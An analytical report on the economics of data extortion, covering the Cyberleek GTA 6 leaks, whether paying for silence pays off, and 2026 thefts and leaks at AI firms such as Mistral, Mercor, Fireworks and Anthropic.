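Cyberleek published a manifesto against digital pre-orders and Rockstar's decision not to sell the game on disc. Cyberleek also had a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends almost entirely on how much attention it gets. *GTA 6 Gas Leak* (Francis, 2026) reports that trading in the token surged 80% after one leak, days after the token launched. Cyberleek watermarked the footage with a link for buying the token and offered to sell advertising space on future leaks. VGC's *Cyberleek claims to release development build of GTA 6* (2026) reports that fans had to pay to vote on what came out next. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security told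 Kapko that each source of income "pays out in proportion to how many people are watching".

Cyberleek also collected a fee on every trade of the token, so each leak could earn money by prompting trades. According to a message on one video, Cyberleek measured viewers' support by the token's trading volume and price, and the leaks would stop without that support.

Depending on an audience had a drawback. *Cyberleek Has Been Punished For Spoiling A GTA 6 Cutscene* (Parreno, 2026) reports that the token's market value, the price of one token multiplied by the number in existence, fell to 9 million dollars and then to about 4.2 million after Cyberleek released a scene from the story. The article attributes the fall to fans who did not want spoilers. Hours before the Netflix programme, Cyberleek withdrew about 250,000 dollars. A forum user's analysis, relayed in *Cyberleek Has Cashed Out On Their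 GTA 6 Leaks* (Parreno, 2026), put the sum at 260,000 to 270,000 dollars, all from transaction fees.

Take-Two responded by requesting subpoenas against Discord, Google, Microsoft and X on 20 August (Valentine, 2026, *Discord denies receiving subpoena from Take-Two amid Cyberleek leaks*). American copyright law lets a rights holder seek a subpoena ordering an online service to identify a user accused of infringement. Judges quickly approved all but the one against Google, and Cyberleek's websites were offline by 24 August.

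However, the leaker was already copying the site elsewhere (Parreno, 2026, *Cyberleek Down*). It was also uncertain whether the subpoenas would identify the right person, because Cyberleek denied owning any account on X. Take-Two later asked the court to seal the details of a further request to Discord, arguing that publicity could "tip off the alleged infringers" (quoted in Parreno, 2026, *Take-Two Files For Second Sealed Discord Subpoena To Catch GTA 6 Leakers*).

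Tom's Hardware's *Cyberleek threatens full GTA 6 build leak unless Take-Two apologizes* reports that in October Cyberleek threatened to release a full build of GTA 6, meaning a complete set of the game's files, unless Take-Two apologised and sold the game on disc. Cyberleek also promised to release the build if the token reached a market value of 30 million dollars, but the token crashed.

On 14 October GamesRadar+'s *Rockstar wins without doing anything as Cyberleek retreats after meme coin crashes* reported that Cyberleek had announced an end to the leaks. Cyberleek offered clips from the final missions as proof of having the ending, but promised not to publish it because that would hurt players. The leaker also claimed to have a dead man's switch that would release spoilers automatically if someone took action against Cyberleek. Such a switch would address the doubt that Schelling described,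 because nobody would have to decide to carry out the threat. But claiming to have one is as easy as claiming a theft, and Cyberleek offered no proof that the switch existed.

Cyberleek returned on 19 November, after the game went on sale, and released what was supposedly the full Xbox build through a file-sharing network, but left out the main executable, the file needed to start the game. *GTA 6 Build Leak* (CriticalPixel, 2026) gives the size as 209 gigabytes. *GTA 6 Leaker Drops Full Xbox Build Minus One File* (Velasco, 2026) notes that Cyberleek promised to release the missing file on 23 November, or sooner if the token reached 15 million dollars, half the earlier target. *Cyberleek Is Leaking GTA 6's XBOX Build* (Parreno, 2026) cites one outsider who said other files were missing too, and another who thought the build was older than the game on sale.

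Cyberleek released the executable on 23 November, the last day of the countdown, which suggests the token had not reached its target. Within hours, programmers trying to adapt the game for PCs said it "almost boots", according to GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 PC version is close, modders say after Cyberleek releases executable*. At that point it showed a black screen and the sound cut out.

The November release shows how badly the equal-batch model can fit. Measured in gigabytes, Cyberleek had published nearly all the data, but it had withheld the one file players needed to run the game. An extortionist with this kind of data can publish most of it without losing much leverage, as long as nobody else can rebuild the missing part.

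Vastaamo's extortionist asked for money to stop publishing, whereas Cyberleek used the token to ask the public for money to publish more. Publication is in one respect easier to sell than silence, because buyers can check whether a promised file has appeared but can't check that a thief has deleted every copy. Cyberleek's threat to stop without support was weak, though, since the leaker published the executable anyway and anyone who had waited got it free.

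In April of that year, Rockstar had already faced a more ordinary extortion attempt, when a group called ShinyHunters stole some of its data and demanded a ransom. Rockstar did not pay, and Parreno (2026), in *A Hacker Who Attacked GTA 6 Dev Rockstar Games Has Been Caught*, judges that the resulting leak did little damage. Refusing to pay denied ShinyHunters a ransom, but it could not cut off Cyberleek's income, which came from fans and speculators. An AI lab's commitment not to pay would have the same limitation if enough people wanted to see its stolen files.

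## What a payment for silence buys

Paying for silence lowers the chance that the data will be published. The extortionist may publish it anyway, or may never publish it even if the victim refuses to pay. The victim should therefore compare the price with the harm that paying is likely to prevent, which can be far less than the harm a leak would do.

### The payment inequality

Let p be the chance that the data comes out if the victim refuses to pay, and q the chance that it comes out if the victim pays. L is again the loss from publication, R is the ransom, and F is the expected cost of further demands that come because the victim paid. A victim that refuses expects to lose pL. A victim that pays expects to lose R + F + qL. In money terms alone, paying makes sense only if the second sum is smaller, which means:

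R + F < (p − q)L

The most useful estimates of p and q come from *The Ransom Dilemma*, an analysis by the cyber-insurer Resilience of extortion claims from 2024 and 2025. It found that the promises that clients paid for failed 30 to 40% of the time. Infosecurity Magazine reports from the same study that the data leaked in 40 to 50% of cases when victims refused to pay.

At the midpoints, the probability of publication is 45% after refusing and 35% after paying. If publication would cost a company 20 million dollars, refusing has an expected cost of 9 million dollars. Paying still leaves an expected loss of 7 million from publication, so it is cheaper than refusing only if the ransom and any further demands total less than 2 million. The table shows how this limit changes with the two probabilities.

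| Chance of a leak after refusing | Chance of a leak after paying | Ceiling on R + F if L is 20 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 35% | 2 million |
| 50% | 30% | 4 million |
| 40% | 40% | nothing |
| 45% | 0% | 9 million |

The second and third rows use the ends of Resilience's ranges. The last row assumes an extortionist who always keeps his word. Comparing it with the first row shows that unreliable promises reduce the value of silence by more than three-quarters.

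L should exclude costs that a company bears whether or not it pays, such as the cost of telling customers and regulators about the theft. If such costs made up half of the 20 million dollars, L would be 10 million and the ceiling would be 1 million.

Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) describes a client, an architecture and design firm, that received a $2 million demand. Negotiators brought it down to $800,000. By then the firm had restored its locked files and judged the stolen data unimportant, so it refused to pay for silence. Assuming payment would have cut the chance of publication by ten percentage points, paying $800,000 would have been worthwhile only if the firm stood to lose more than $8 million from publication.

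### How reliable the ten-point gap is

The companies in Resilience's figures that paid probably differed from those that refused. A company with very damaging files is more willing to pay, and an extortionist may be more eager to publish or sell such files if the company refuses. If the payers' data would have leaked 70% of the time had they refused, paying would have cut their risk by 35 percentage points, and the ceiling in the example would be 7 million dollars.

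The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Advisers forecast what an established group will do from its record of pricing, negotiating and leaking. If victims mostly pay the groups with better records, a company that pays an average group will do worse than Resilience's payers did.

A difference between payers and refusers could also arise by chance. With 50 cases in each group, a ten-point difference would have a margin of error of about 19 points either way. Distinguishing that difference from zero by the usual statistical standard would take more than 180 cases in each group. Extortion made up only about 6% of the claims Resilience received in the first half of 2026, so large samples are hard to collect.

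The two percentages may not measure the same thing. Infosecurity Magazine describes the figure for victims who paid as covering data that criminals leaked, sold or shared, but mentions only leaks for those who refused. A private sale can do a company far less damage than publication, or far more if the buyer is a competitor.

Some leaks also surface years later, and a study of claims from 2024 and 2025 is too recent to include many of them. Data will continue to leak from both groups, but probably more from the victims who paid, because an extortionist who isn't paid has a reason to publish soon after the deadline. The gap between the groups will therefore tend to narrow with time.

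The insurer Resilience has a financial interest in victims refusing to pay, since it may have to cover the ransom. It argues in its midyear report that a company that refuses keeps its policy limit for later costs, such as defending a class action. Andrew Bayers, its head of threat intelligence, says in Resilience's *Risk Briefing* that victims can have "zero assurance" that an extortionist will keep his promise. That is true of any single case, but the insurer's figures suggest that paying helps a little on average.

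### Why promises of deletion fail

An extortion group that plans to attack more companies has a reason to keep its promises, because future victims won't pay a known liar. WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among American water utilities, was puzzled by an early Coveware report of broken promises because it thought ransomware groups had learned years before that their profits depended on their credibility.

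According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, many advisers recommended paying LockBit, once the most successful of these groups, because it seemed to have a strong financial incentive to keep its promises. In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and other police forces raided the group's systems and found data it had claimed to delete. Veeam, the software company that owns Coveware, says LockBit had hit about 7,000 victims over two years and had not intentionally deleted any of their data since 2022.

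Many of LockBit's payers may have received the silence they wanted, even where the group kept their data. A group that wants to protect its reputation has a reason not to publish a payer's files, but little reason to delete them, because victims can't check whether it has done so. The group could still use the files if it stops caring about its reputation, and anyone who later breaks into its servers could take them. Some extortionists have no reputation to protect. Individuals and very small groups accounted for 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026.

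In June 2026, a new group called Icarus stole sales records, including price quotes, that the market-intelligence company Klue held for its customers. On 24 June, Klue told them that it was in contact with Icarus and that the group said it was taking steps to delete the data. According to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), reports then emerged that someone had broken into Icarus itself, and another group posted what appeared to be Klue customers' data with a new ransom demand. Coveware writes that a payment had "purportedly" bought the deletion, so the payment is not certain. If Klue did pay, it may have bought silence from a group that, like Vastaamo's extortionist, had lost control of the data.

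In 2024 UnitedHealth paid a ransom of 22 million dollars in bitcoin, partly to protect patients' data, after an attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States. UnitedHealth's chief executive confirmed the sum to a Senate committee. The ransomware group, known as ALPHV or BlackCat, apparently kept all the money and shut down. A partner who claimed to have carried out the attack said that he had not received his share and that he still had the data. In April a second group, RansomHub, demanded another ransom and posted some of the files.

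According to Resilience, the school software maker PowerSchool paid 3 million dollars, watched a recording of the thief dragging the files into the trash, and then told its customers that the data was gone. Individual school districts later received demands over the same data.

These cases show several ways an extortionist's promise can fail, but not how often that happens, because a kept promise doesn't make the news and the victim is unlikely to mention it.

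Ray Umerley, Veeam's security chief for Coveware, suggests that boards ask whether payment changes "the probability, timing, or severity of future harm". The case for paying is strongest on timing, since Veeam accepts that payment may reduce the risk of release in the short or medium term. A delay can be worth paying for when the data loses its value quickly. A company about to announce a merger might gain a good deal from a two-month delay, but a patient's therapy notes will be as sensitive in ten years as they are now.

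### The cost of further demands

Estimates of how often payers face a second demand differ more than sevenfold. IT Brew's *Paying a ransom doesn't stop cybercriminals* reports that 37% of payers faced one, according to a survey of 953 security professionals in 12 countries by Proofpoint, a security company. ITPro's *Companies are still paying ransoms to cyber criminals despite official advice* gives 22% for the British respondents. Cyentia's *Mitigating Ransomware's Impact, Vol. 1* found such demands in fewer than 5% of cases.

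All of these figures cover ransomware in general. A double-extortion victim who pays for a decryption key may then have to decide whether to pay for silence too, and survey respondents could reasonably call that a second demand. Victims in theft-only cases pay only for silence, so the higher figures may overstate their risk of a second demand.

The difference is large enough to change the decision whether to pay. Suppose the company in the example would pay one further demand of the same size, and that the second payment would not reduce its risk of a leak. If the chance of a second demand is 5%, the first ransom must be below about 1.9 million dollars to be worth paying. If the chance is 37%, it must be below about 1.46 million, so a ransom of 1.7 million would no longer be worth paying.

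A company can also decide in advance to refuse any second demand. F then consists mainly of lawyers' fees and staff time. It excludes the risk that the extortionist publishes after the refusal, because q already includes that risk.

Resilience's midyear report cites a more alarming number from a survey of 1,100 security leaders by CrowdStrike, another security company. Attackers returned to 83% of the organisations that had paid. But a company with weak defences is likely to suffer another attack whether or not it pays. F should include only attacks that would not have happened if the victim had refused, and the figure comes with no rate for victims that refused.

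Paying could also raise or lower a company's legal costs, depending on how a court sees the payment. Jud Dressler, who runs Resilience's Risk Operations Center, said that lawyers in class actions have asked why a company gave money to a criminal when it could have compensated the people whose data it lost. Bayers pointed out that some companies pay so that they can tell a court they did everything reasonable to protect those people.

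### How many victims pay, and how much

In the second quarter of 2026, Coveware handled cases in which attackers stole data without encrypting it, and 15% of those victims paid, the lowest share it had recorded. Across all its cases, including those with encryption, the share was 19%, down from 36% two years earlier. The median payment was $150,000, but a few victims paid very large sums to keep data private, which raised the average to $1.88 million.

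Those figures moved sharply in the next quarter. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) puts the average payment from July to September at about $1.03 million and the median at $400,000. The share of theft-only victims who paid rose slightly, which Coveware regards as normal variation. Nearly 80% of all incidents ended without a payment, and when so few victims pay, a handful of cases can move both the average and the median. Both figures also include ransoms for decryption keys, so neither gives the price of silence alone.

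If we take the midpoints of Resilience's ranges and ignore further demands, a payment makes sense when publication would cost the victim more than ten times the amount paid. That threshold is $1.5 million for a payment of $150,000 and $18.8 million for a payment of $1.88 million.

Victims now refuse extortionists even when their leverage seems strong. In 2025, CL0P stole data from companies that used Oracle's E-Business Suite, software for running finance and other operations. The data was often sensitive, and the victims generally couldn't reconstruct what the group had taken. But Coveware found that fewer of them engaged with the group than in almost any of its earlier campaigns.

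Other firms' figures give a less tidy picture:

- GuidePoint, a security company that negotiates for victims, saw the share of its clients who paid fall from 50% to just under 21% in a year. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, notes that the later figure represents about six clients out of 29.
- IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* reports that payments in cases handled by the consultancies S-RM and FGS Global went up, from 14% of ransomware victims in 2024 to 24% in 2025.
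- In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of victims whose data the attackers had encrypted paid.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the samples. GuidePoint says that its cases tend to be severe and that many of its clients have cyber insurance, which can make a ransom cheaper for the company deciding whether to pay. Sophos counts victims who needed their files back. Veeam says that Coveware's figures come from observed cases and are not a representative sample of the market. All of these companies also sell security products or help victims respond to attacks, so they have a commercial interest in how worried their readers are.

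A low payment rate doesn't prove that refusing is the better choice. Many victims refuse because publishing their stolen files would do little harm, so the rate doesn't show what the few with highly damaging files should do. Refusal also hasn't made attacks rarer yet. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026.

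### Why some victims still pay

Instructure, the company behind the teaching platform Canvas, made a deal with the extortion group ShinyHunters in May 2026. The group had threatened to leak data about 275 million people at nearly 9,000 schools, according to OPB's *Deal reached with hackers to delete data* (2026). Instructure said the hackers had returned the data and supplied "digital shred logs" as evidence of deletion. It would not say whether it had paid, but its statement strongly suggests that it did, according to Help Net Security's *Instructure took a risky approach to recover stolen Canvas data*.

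Washington Examiner's *Educational system Canvas says it reached a deal with hackers* (2026) reports that the company thought criminals might not destroy everything, but that the deal made a public leak and separate demands on its customers less likely. This argument is sound if q is well below p. Three months earlier, Allison Nixon of the security consultancy Unit 221B had given a reason to doubt that it is, telling Krebs on Security (2026) that victims should not trust SLSH, a criminal collective whose full name includes ShinyHunters, to destroy stolen data.

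The largest known payments for silence in 2026 came from American law firms extorted by the Silent Ransom Group, also called Luna Moth. The group steals files without encrypting anything and often opens with a demand in the millions, according to Steen (2026) of S-RM. Paganini (2026), in *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files*, reports that the group allegedly took that sum from 27 firms in six months, an average of about $7.7 million each. Coveware names these payments as a main cause of its high average for the second quarter.

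L is unusually large for a law firm because its files contain clients' confidential legal advice and the details of unfinished deals, and clients who see their secrets online may leave or sue. The firms also had reason to think p was high. Hackread's *Silent Ransom Group Uses Fast Flux Botnet* counted at least 38 law firms that had suffered leaks after the group's attacks. ABA Journal's *Jones Day is latest BigLaw firm to fall victim* reports that on 30 March the group posted data from Jones Day, which said the intruder had accessed old files belonging to ten clients. These leaks show that the group carried out its threats, but nobody can estimate p from them without knowing how many firms refused to pay.

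If paying lowers the chance of a leak by only ten percentage points, a ransom of $7.7 million makes sense only if a leak would cost more than $77 million. A firm with a billion dollars in yearly revenue could lose that much if clients who provided 8% of its business left for a year. If the firm expected payment to cut the risk from 90% to 30%, paying would make sense if a leak would cost more than about $13 million. The partners who paid may therefore have judged their own interests correctly, even though the same payment would be a bad bargain for most companies.

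Some victims also paid to keep the theft itself secret, but it did not stay secret. In early October 2026, an unidentified person posted thousands of the Russian extortion group's internal messages online. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending 'agents' into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) describes members tracking dozens of victims and haggling over multimillion-dollar payments. The archive also contains boasting and abandoned plans, but the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis linked payment addresses in it to known extortions by the group. Coveware says the messages identified several victims that had paid to keep their incidents private.

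The group may have kept every promise it made to those firms about their files, but it could not protect its records of who had paid. Something similar happened to a US government body that paid a group called Kairos about a million dollars to keep stolen files private. The Hacker News' *U.S. Government Entity Paid Kairos $1 Million in Data-Theft Extortion Case* (2026) describes how the researcher Rakesh Krishnan reconstructed the deal from a leaked negotiation chat and the payment trail. He did not name the victim, but the chat pointed to a county in Ohio.

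## Thefts and leaks at AI companies so far

The law firms that the Silent Ransom Group extorted in 2026 reportedly paid about $7.7 million each on average. Nobody has documented an AI company paying that much. In the best-documented demand on an AI company, the thieves asked for $25,000 in a forum post that also offered the files to anyone else who wanted them.

### Mistral's code for 25,000 dollars

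The victim was Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of some of its models and sells access to others. The thieves, who called themselves TeamPCP, specialised in supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or services supplied by others. According to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026), the group hid malicious code in widely used free software, collected the login credentials of developers who installed it, and used them to tamper with more software. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told Krebs on Security (2026) that TeamPCP was more "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" than a structured crew.

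In May 2026 the group tampered with TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) says the attack involved one developer's device and led to contaminated versions of the software kits that customers use to connect to Mistral's models. Each contaminated version stayed online for roughly three hours. The company found "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure" and closed its investigation on 14 May. The advisory does not mention stolen code.

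Within days of the attack, someone posting as TeamPCP offered about 450 of Mistral's code repositories, the folders in which programmers keep a project's code and its history, on a criminal forum. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* describes an archive of about 5 gigabytes, supposedly covering how Mistral trains, tests and runs its models. The seller wanted $25,000 from a single buyer and threatened to leak everything for free if no one bought it within a week. Mistral could be the buyer, according to the post as quoted in PixelMind AI's *TeamPCP Hackers Put 450 Mistral AI Repos and 5GB of Source Code*: "they can pay this and we will shred these permanently".

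The offer looked like an auction, but it was also data extortion, because TeamPCP set a price for Mistral, promised to delete the data and threatened to publish it. No report mentions an earlier private demand. Vastaamo's extortionist could sell only to the company and its patients, whereas TeamPCP could hope that a stranger would pay if Mistral refused.

The post listed only repository names, much like the file tree in the Nintendo case, and included no samples. One name, "pfizer-rfp-2025", suggests a bid to work for the drug company Pfizer, so the archive may have held material about Mistral's customers as well as its methods.

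At its claimed size, TeamPCP's archive was probably too small to hold the weights of Mistral's largest models. Five gigabytes spread over 450 repositories is about 11 megabytes each, which is plausible for code. Each weight commonly takes up two bytes, so the whole archive could have held at most 2.5 billion weights, a small fraction of the number in those models.

Mistral gave a fuller statement to the security news site BleepingComputer, as reported in TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The company confirmed that the attackers had compromised a system for managing its code, but said the affected data was not part of its core repositories. It also said that its hosted services, the user data it manages, and its research and testing environments were intact. This doesn't contradict TeamPCP's claim to have research code, because someone can copy such code from a code-management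 system without touching the machines researchers run it on.

Resilience's figures imply that paying is worthwhile when a company stands to lose more than ten times the ransom, so paying 25,000 dollars would be worthwhile for a company that stood to lose more than 250,000 dollars. But TeamPCP was unusually unlikely to keep a promise to delete data. Mon Guide Finance reports that TeamPCP gave other criminal groups, including ShinyHunters, access to its stolen data in return for a share of any ransoms. ShinyHunters then extorted victims on its own, paid TeamPCP nothing and publicly broke with it.

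Google revealed in September that one of its analysts had infiltrated TeamPCP in March and joined about a dozen members in its internal chat. The analyst could reach the server where the group kept stolen credentials, and Google used this access to warn victims. Investigators separately found backups of stolen data in online storage linked to a suspect's email address. It is unclear whether Mistral's code was in any of these places, but a group this loose could not have known that it was destroying the last copy.

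### The code comes back on sale

It is also unclear whether TeamPCP found a buyer in May or carried out its threat to leak the code. On 17 September, a post titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" appeared on a cybercrime forum. The next day, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that Mistral had denied that anyone had broken into its systems. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) observed that the code on sale looked a lot like what had leaked in May.

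If the seller really had that code, a buyer who had paid for exclusive ownership may have resold it, or TeamPCP or one of its partners may have kept a copy. The seller could also have downloaded a free leak and hoped to find a customer who didn't know about it. In each case, the code was still circulating after four months, and someone thought it was worth advertising.

Arrests had not taken it off the market either. Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August, three weeks before the new listing. According to The Record, the authorities allege both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP and received cryptocurrency for their roles. Arrests can stop an extortionist from making further demands, but they don't remove copies that other people hold.

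After the second listing, Mistral had to answer questions about a theft it had treated as closed since May. Source code loses value as programmers replace it, so after four months it is probably less useful to a competitor. Details about customers or how a company tests its models for weaknesses may stay useful for longer.

### Mercor and the labs it worked for

Mercor confirmed a breach in the spring of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The company recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce data for training AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and investors valued it at 10 billion dollars in late 2025.

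The Mercor breach began with another TeamPCP attack, this time on LiteLLM, free software that connects applications to AI services. Developers typically download it millions of times a day. The malicious code was found and removed within hours, but it had already collected cloud keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations, according to an analysis by the security firm CloudSEK cited by Krebs on Security. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

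Lapsus$, an older extortion group, then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, 800 times the size of the Mistral archive. It posted samples that appeared to include workplace messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Nobody has established how Lapsus$ got the data, but researchers at the security firm Wiz believed that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$. Mercor said it had "moved promptly" to contain the incident but did not answer Nolan's questions about Lapsus$.

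The evidence for a ransom demand is indirect. *AISN #71*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, reports that the hackers auctioned the data and that a person familiar with the situation said Mercor had paid the ransom. Neither the sum nor the terms are public. This is the only payment reported in any of the incidents described here. The newsletter also says it was unclear whether the hackers would sell or release the data anyway.

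Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, according to Wired reporting relayed by Infinity Compliance, and other AI companies reviewed theirs. Unconfirmed reports said the thieves might have taken datasets that Mercor's customers used and information about those customers' secret projects. The examples a lab orders from a supplier can reveal what it is trying to teach its next model, so a competitor could learn from the data even without training on it.

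A supplier might therefore refuse to pay when its customers would have wanted it to, or pay against their wishes. For Mercor, L in the payment inequality includes harm to Anthropic or Meta only to the extent that they would leave, sue or demand compensation. A lab that has committed not to pay could later discover that a supplier had paid criminals over the lab's data.

Paying a ransom could not have stopped Meta from pausing its work with Mercor once the breach was known. R.'s *The LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack That Exposed Mercor* reports that Mercor also faced several class actions and that the thieves may have taken the personal data of 40,000 workers.

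### Fireworks AI and theft without a known demand

Fireworks AI, which had more than 10,000 customers, discovered the first of its two October breaches on the 6th. The thieves took billing and account information and secrets (the digital keys that programs use to identify themselves to each other).

The second breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Greig reports that the intruder reached those machines through the provider the next day and ran an unauthorised program on them. This time the losses included datasets and other AI-related data.

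Fireworks told its customer Notion about the incident on 2 November and warned on 6 November that the intruders might have accessed customer data. Notion then had to acknowledge the theft of its users' AI conversations (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mauvaise surprise, Notion découvre que des conversations avec son IA ont été*). Some of those users had probably never heard of Fireworks or its cloud provider.

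The warning that customer data might be involved came thirteen days after the intruder got onto the development machines. An extortionist who set a 48-hour deadline, as ShadowByt3$ did, could have sent Notion a demand and let the deadline pass before Notion knew it had lost anything.

There is no public evidence that anyone sent such a demand to Fireworks or its customers, though someone may have done so privately. Criminals can also make money from an AI company's systems without extorting anyone. Fireworks connected its breaches to a wave of what Google calls LLMjacking, in which thieves use or resell a company's access to AI models and leave the company with the bill. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victims cut off the thieves' access.

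Those are the amounts billed to the victims, and thieves who resell access presumably charge less. Even so, a day of stolen computing could plausibly earn them as much as TeamPCP was asking for Mistral's code, and they don't have to negotiate or persuade a buyer that the goods are real. This may be one reason thefts from AI companies have led to so few documented ransom demands.

### What publication did to Claude Code

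Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, a program that lets its AI models write and edit software, with no extortionist involved. An update the company released on 31 March 2026 included a debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct the original code. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* reports that the researcher Chaofan Shou pointed this out on X within hours, and that millions of people viewed his post, which included a download link.

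The file revealed more than 500,000 lines of code for the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions and keeps it working on a task. The file did not include any model's weights.

Anthropic responded with copyright notices, and GitHub, a site where many programmers store their code, took down more than 8,000 copies and adaptations. American law gives online services a strong incentive to remove material when its owner reports an unauthorised copy. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that one programmer had already used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and that version stayed online. A search for the original text won't find a rewritten program, and it is harder to show that a rewrite infringes copyright than that an exact copy does.

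According to CPO Magazine, programmers complained that the notices had also taken down legitimate projects, and Anthropic then cut its request to one copy and 96 forks, which are copies that stay linked to the original. A company trying to remove a leak quickly may not have time to check each copy, and its mistakes give the leak more publicity.

CPO Magazine thought the leak had probably done Anthropic serious harm, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) said the leak would not sink the company but gave every competitor "a free engineering education". Axios' view fits better with the fact that Anthropic's models remained on its own servers. Someone with the leaked code could study how the program worked, but would still need an AI model to run it with.

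The leak therefore gives a rough idea of what a threat to publish source code is worth to an extortionist. Publication would embarrass the lab and help its rivals, and the lab could not reverse it, but the lab could keep selling its product and change the code in later versions. L may be substantial for this kind of source code but too small to justify a ransom of several million dollars, especially if payment lowers the risk only slightly. Code for training models could be more valuable, because it may contain methods that rivals cannot work out from using the finished product.

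*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also accidentally made close to 3,000 internal files public a few days earlier, including a draft announcement of its unreleased model Mythos. An extortionist who had stolen that announcement would have lost all leverage when it became public.

### Earlier leaks of model weights

Model weights had leaked from AI companies before, also without a ransom demand. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights each. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that banned commercial use. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to download them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders also pass pieces of the file to others.

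BitTorrent largely removed the obstacle that file size had posed in the Vastaamo case. At two bytes per number, the four models totaled roughly 235 gigabytes, far more than the Vastaamo archive. But each new BitTorrent downloader adds capacity, and no single server holds the only public copy.

Meta said it would go on sharing its models with approved researchers. It asked GitHub and Hugging Face to remove material connected with the leak, but the copies kept spreading. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on an ordinary laptop. Two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta in June to criticise how it had released the model. In July, Meta let anyone download the weights of its successor, Llama 2, and allowed most commercial uses. The leak may have influenced that decision, but Meta had already favoured sharing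 its models.

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's unpublished models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. The file was a quantised version, with weights rounded to take up less space, which usually lowers quality slightly.

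Mensch said the model was old and that Mistral had made good progress since. He did not demand that Hugging Face take the model down, and jokingly suggested the uploader might credit Mistral. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak to its source.

Neither company would have gained much by paying someone not to publish the weights. Meta was already giving LLaMA to outsiders, and Mistral had trained Miqu on top of Llama 2, whose weights were public. A lab that keeps its best weights on its own servers would lose far more from a leak. Still, both cases show that a takedown notice can do little once people want a model and can run it themselves.

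### Suppliers, prices and public statements

All three thefts of 2026 involved outside companies or shared software. TeamPCP's attack on TanStack gave thieves a way into Mistral, and its attack on LiteLLM gave them a way into Mercor. A breach at a cloud provider exposed Fireworks and, through Fireworks, Notion. Nintendo's staff surveys were also stolen through a supplier. Mon Guide Finance reports that TeamPCP's attacks also reached OpenAI employees' computers.

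In April 2026, unauthorised users in a private online forum reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly. Davies (2026) reports that they got in through an outside vendor. Using a model this way doesn't give anyone its weights, and Anthropic could close the accounts. But the case shows that a lab's partners can undermine its decision to restrict a model.

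AI companies depend on the same free software as other organisations, so many of these thieves may not have been targeting AI companies. A group that collects credentials from 2,500 organisations can sort through them afterwards to find the ones that give access to something valuable. A lab could protect its weights very well and still lose training data from a supplier, or code from one developer's computer.

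The low prices probably reflect what TeamPCP thought another criminal would pay. In the same month as the Mistral listing, it asked at least 50,000 dollars for GitHub's internal code. Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached* reports that GitHub confirmed roughly 3,800 repositories were copied, so the price was about 13 dollars per repository, compared with 56 dollars for Mistral's. TeamPCP said the GitHub offer was not a ransom, according to SOCRadar, but it threatened to leak the code if nobody made an acceptable bid.

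Buyers of stolen code have several reasons to bid low. They can't be sure the seller won't give the files to anyone else, and they need skill and time to make money from the code. A legitimate competitor also takes a serious legal risk by using stolen code. An extortionist who sells silence to the victim can instead base the price on what the victim fears losing, as the Silent Ransom Group apparently did with law firms.

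The asking price is therefore a poor measure of the harm. Larsen estimated that TeamPCP earned only a few tens of thousands of dollars from its stolen credentials, while Australian police put the victims' cleanup costs at several hundred million. The Center for AI Safety suggested that the data stolen in the spring attacks could be worth billions. That figure may be closer to what the data cost to produce, or could earn its owners, than to what a thief could get for it.

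Companies have tended to be more specific about what was not taken than about what was. Mistral named the systems that were intact but said only that what it lost was outside its core repositories. Anthropic assured users that the Claude Code leak had exposed no credentials. Fireworks was more forthcoming, listing the kinds of data involved and updating its notice as the investigation went on.

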